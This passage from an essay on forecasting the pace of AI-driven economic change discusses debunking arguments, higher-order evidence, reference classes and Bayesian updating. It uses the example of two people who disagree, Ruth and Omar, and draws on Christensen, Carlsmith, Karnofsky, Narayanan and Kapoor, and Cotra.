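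The first step can also fail, because a belief may have several causes, and some causes are good reasons. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because you remember that his name is Owen. That memory causes the belief and also justifies it. Omar may have heard about rapid change from his colleagues but still believe in it because of METR's measurements of how long tasks took. His bias could make him give those measurements too much weight, but it can't change the measurements themselves.

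Both sides make such arguments in print. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls the idea that AI will build better versions of itself a "warmed-over version" of something futurists have promoted since the 1960s. The idea's age doesn't count against it. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 and can't have fitted it to today's AI, so evidence that AI is now speeding up AI research would confirm an old prediction. Newport also says that AI companies are many technical innovations away from superintelligence. That is a claim about AI itself, and METR's later estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is some evidence against it.

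*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, a wish the writer admits to sharing. That wish could explain why the essay has so many readers, but it doesn't make its argument wrong.

Debunking works better when the evidence is people's opinions. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines the expert surveys that Nick Bostrom used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that human-level AI would probably arrive by mid-century. About 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the surveys' organisers ran, and Fisher and Severini suspect that many already believed in a coming "singularity", when technological progress becomes explosively fast. If they did, the surveys provide less evidence than they seem to. Even if the surveys provided no evidence, though, the predicted dates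 could still be right.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

Ruth and Omar also have to decide what to do about their own biases. Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for evidence about whether a person has reasoned well. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen, 2010) gives the example of a doctor who diagnoses a patient and then learns from a nurse that she herself has been awake for 36 hours. Her lack of sleep isn't evidence about the patient's illness, but she should still be less confident in her diagnosis until she has rechecked her thinking.

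A doctor who hasn't slept can decide how much to lower her confidence in a diagnosis by asking how often doctors who are this tired and this sure turn out to be right. Suppose that when she feels 90% sure, she is right 90% of the time if she has slept and 70% of the time if she hasn't. She should lower her confidence to 70%, but the diagnosis is still her best guess. Learning that one's reasoning is unreliable usually moves a person back towards what they would have thought without it, but gives them no reason to believe the opposite.

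Good evidence of a mistake can oblige someone to doubt a conclusion even if they made no mistake in reaching it. In another of Christensen's examples, someone solves a logic puzzle correctly and then learns that their coffee contained a drug. The drug leaves people feeling normal but makes 80% of them answer such puzzles wrong almost every time. Even if the other 20% always answer correctly, the person's answer has only about a 20% chance of being right on this evidence, so they should now think it is probably wrong, although it is correct.

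Correcting an error of known direction and size can also reverse a view. Christensen mentions a weather forecaster who learns that his forecasts have been too optimistic. Suppose it was sunny on 60% of the days when he gave an 80% chance of sun, and on 40% of the days when he gave a 55% chance. The next time he is inclined to say 80%, he should say 60% and still expect sun, but when he is inclined to say 55%, he should say 40% and expect cloud. To make this correction, he needs a record of how his past forecasts turned out. Superforecasters have such a record for AI benchmarks, but no one has one for transformative change, so Ruth and Omar can know that a bias exists without knowing how much to correct for it.

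Omar should therefore lower his confidence if he has reason to think a bias has affected this forecast and he hasn't already corrected for it. If writing down contrary reasons has moved him from 80% to 70%, a further cut for the same overconfidence would correct for it twice. He could also ask for a separate forecast from someone outside the AI industry, who doesn't share the bias.

Christensen points out that this kind of evidence affects people differently, even when they all know the same facts. The drugged person should doubt their answer, but a friend who solved the puzzle without drinking the coffee has no reason to doubt hers. Similarly, if Ruth has studied METR's data herself, Omar's biases give him a reason to doubt his reading of the data but don't give her a reason to doubt her own.

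Disagreement can be higher-order evidence too. Christensen describes two friends who work out their equal shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and in past disagreements each has been right equally often. Each should become about as confident in the other's answer as in their own, but neither should settle on $44, which nobody calculated. If Ruth took Omar as seriously as these friends take each other, she would give substantial probability to his picture of the next decade, but she wouldn't predict growth halfway between 2% and 22%. But the friends know from years of checked bills that they are equally reliable, and Ruth and Omar have no comparable record.

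The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* adds evidence of "irrelevant influences", such as the discovery that one would hold different religious beliefs if one had grown up in a different community. Suppose Ruth thinks she would agree with Omar if she had taken a job at his company. She should ask what she would have learned there. If she would have made different friends but learned nothing relevant, she has a reason to be less sure of her present view.

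Philosophers haven't agreed on an exact rule. Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, finds it highly plausible that people should lower their confidence in such cases, but says that attempts to state precisely how this works have run into problems. The difficulty in the tired doctor's case is that the symptoms may strongly support her diagnosis, while her tiredness is a reason to doubt her judgment that they do. Bradley proposes that "ought" means different things in different contexts, so different answers to what she ought to believe can each be true.

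### "Too strange to be true"

Ruth may not have an argument against Omar, only a feeling that the world he describes is too strange to be real. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky challenged this feeling in his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*. Ruth thinks of 2% growth as normal, but economies grew far more slowly until a couple of centuries ago.

The world economy cannot keep growing at 2% a year. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Growth must therefore slow or collapse at some point, perhaps after first speeding up a great deal. Since 8,200 years is short compared with the history of our species, people alive today are already living in a very unusual period. The fact that a forecast implies unusual times is therefore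 a poor reason to reject it.

This removes an objection to rapid change but provides little evidence that it will come soon. If the present rate had to end within 8,200 years and was equally likely to end in any decade, the chance of it ending in the next decade would be about 0.12%, and it might end in a slowdown. Fisher and Severini also consider that the growth of recent centuries may be an anomaly, but as a reason progress might level off this century.

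In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different reason to distrust the feeling. He writes about the danger of AI, but his reasoning applies equally to its pace. Carlsmith accepted the arguments for taking the danger seriously years before it felt real to him. He once asked a colleague how to imagine AI killing people, but the answer, "whirling knives", didn't help. At first he took his lack of fear as a sign that the arguments might be wrong.

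He came to trust his feelings less after noticing that they changed in response to things he had fully expected. In 2023, for example, he read about 25 AI characters in a simulated town who organised a Valentine's Day party. He immediately felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, although he had already been nearly certain that someone would build such a town. Expected news contains little evidence, so his earlier feelings must not have reflected something he already knew.

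A similar problem affected Carlsmith's forecasts. In a 2021 report, he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that AI advanced enough to cause one would exist by then. These figures implied a risk of just under 8% if such AI arrived. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

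Ruth can check her own forecast in the same way. Suppose she gives transformative change within ten years a 10% chance, and gives an 80% chance that AI will be completing month-long projects by itself within two years. Those figures imply that once AI is completing such projects, her probability of transformative change should be at most 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%, even if the change is impossible without such AI. If she expects to raise her forecast to 40% when she sees this happen, her forecast today should be at least 0.80 × 40%, or 32%, because it should equal the average of the forecasts she expects to make later.

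Either the 10% or the 40% is wrong. Carlsmith tends to trust the later judgment, because his future self will have seen more. But he also describes someone afraid of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. That person shouldn't raise their estimate now. Ruth's 40% could be a similar mistake, since people tend to overreact to striking demonstrations. She can find out by working out in advance what the projects would show. She should raise the 10% if they would remove her main reason for doubting rapid change, but prepare to discount her reaction if they would only impress her.

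### When the feeling deserves weight

The feeling may also contain information. Ruth has probably seen dozens of technologies arrive with great publicity and spread slowly, and she could have learned a rough outside view from them without being able to list them. Her feeling should be most reliable for questions that resemble her experience, such as how quickly hospitals will adopt a new tool, and less reliable for the effects of AI that can do research, because she has never seen anything like it. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to scepticism about imminent superintelligence, argues that a forecast of the fastest transformation in history starts with low odds and needs strong evidence, because extraordinary things rarely happen.

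Explicit arguments can also contain errors that nobody has found yet. In the early 1900s, the American historian Henry Adams generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". As Fisher and Severini recount, he predicted that by 2025 at the latest, progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". A reader in 1909 who thought the conclusion absurd would have been right, even if they couldn't find the flaw in the argument.

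Arguments for slow change can fail in the same way. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalls one from around 2018 to 2021. It started from OpenAI's finding that the computing power used for training was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so the trend would have to stop, and progress would stall unless AGI arrived first. But the doubling time turned out to be closer to six to ten months, so the limit was much further away than the argument implied.

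The possibility of a hidden error should lower a person's confidence in an argument by an amount that depends on how often such arguments fail. Suppose someone would put the chance of rapid change at 90% if a particular argument were sound, and at 2% without it. If half of such arguments contain a fatal mistake, her estimate should be 46%. To end up at 10%, she would have to think that about 91% of them do. A general suspicion of clever arguments can therefore justify a large discount, but it justifies nearly ignoring them only if the vast majority fail.

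### Which past cases count

Ruth's feeling and Omar's arguments both depend on the choice of a reference class. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so when they call AI normal, they don't mean that its effects will be small. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species that is highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Their reference class is technologies that people gradually built into factories, offices and homes.

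In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues described advanced AI as a "transformative general-purpose technology" and sorted views about it by whether they take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that delay its effects. The view they call technological determinism takes only the potential seriously. They place many AI company leaders in this group, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both assume that a powerful enough AI would overcome the bottlenecks. People with the opposite view treat existing professions and rules as fixed and expect technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think this can gain useful time but can also block progress, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

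They answer yes to both questions. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace, and they value institutions as a source of stability. But they also want those institutions seriously reformed, and society made more resilient instead of relying mainly on making AI systems safe. When they identify a bottleneck, they look for ways to ease it. For example, after observing that clinical trials delay new drugs, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Ruth can't simply cite them to support her prediction of a slow decade, because such reforms would speed up change if they succeeded.

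The two sides now agree on a lot. Williams says that even the best sceptical arguments are about the speed and scale of change, not its direction. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which past cases show what will happen next.

The estimate can depend heavily on how far back someone looks. The richest economies did not grow at anything like 22% a year in any of the 15 decades from the 1870s to the 2010s. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for sparse records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record. This gives a probability of 1/17, or about 6%, for the next decade, which is three times Ruth's 2%. Over the past 12,000 years, two changes on the scale Omar expects have occurred, the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Two in 1,200 decades gives about 0.25% by the same rule. Omar can point out that farming took thousands of years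 to spread while industry took a century or two, so the next transformation could be faster still. But he is extending a trend from only two cases, and those cases also support a very low base rate.

Fisher and Severini argue that such disagreements are philosophical, and that technical knowledge of AI can't settle them. They describe a long dispute between Ray Kurzweil, who expects technological progress to keep accelerating, and the forecaster Theodore Modis. Much of the data in Kurzweil's best-known book came from Modis's research, but Kurzweil saw exponential growth where Modis saw the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that each individual technology levels off but thinks new ones will keep taking over. Modis's preferred curve has failed too. In 2005, he used one to forecast that internet use would level off at about 72% of the population, but in the United States it has reached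 about 92%.

Fisher and Severini say that anyone forecasting transformation must take a position on three questions: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, how much history to use, and whether progress will accelerate, stay steady or stagnate. They think this places a heavy burden of proof on people like Omar. But the first question matters little to the pace of change, because a machine that could do the work of scientists would speed up science whether or not philosophers called it intelligent.

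Ruth's view also needs support, because it assumes that innovation will keep pace with new obstacles. Fisher and Severini cite research suggesting that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. If it does, research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep progress steady. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra notes that some people who expect little change think AI may be necessary just to maintain the old pace. Even if Ruth is right about 2% growth, that could be only because AI does a great deal of research.

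### Observations that would move each side

People on both sides of the dispute have named observations that should change minds. Kapoor and colleagues are testing whether AI agents can do long, open-ended research, partly to get early warning that AI is starting to improve itself. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. They plan to repeat the tests with newer systems, and if reviewers began to accept the papers, that would be evidence against the "growing chasm" that Kapoor and colleagues see between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers. It would not show that hospitals or regulators could adapt any faster.

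Carlsmith lists signs that should reassure people who are worried about AI, including another "AI winter", a long period of stalled progress, and advances in understanding how AI systems work. A sceptic should expect such signs and become less sceptical if they keep failing to appear. Likewise, if Carlsmith eventually meets a very advanced AI and it doesn't seem frightening, he will take that as evidence that he is missing something now.

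Some observations that seem relevant don't help show whether Ruth or Omar is right. Cotra describes two versions of rapid change. In the faster one, AI improves itself for months while physical technology barely speeds up, and then centuries' worth of new technology arrives within months or less. In the slower one, AI has to automate its own factories and chip production first, so the physical world shows signs of acceleration before AI can do all of science. Ordinary-looking factories are evidence against the slower version, but Ruth and someone who expects the faster version would both predict them.

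People can test even a reference class if they treat it as a hypothesis. Suppose Ruth gives a 90% chance that AI will spread the way electricity did, and Omar gives it 10%. They agree that clinical trials have a 10% chance of becoming twice as fast within five years if AI follows electricity's pattern, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. If the trials do speed up, Ruth's probability should fall from 90% to 64%. If they don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8 in favour of the electricity pattern, and Omar's probability should rise from 10% to 17%. One result like this would leave them far apart, but after four independent results of that strength, Omar should think it slightly more likely than not that AI is following electricity's pattern.
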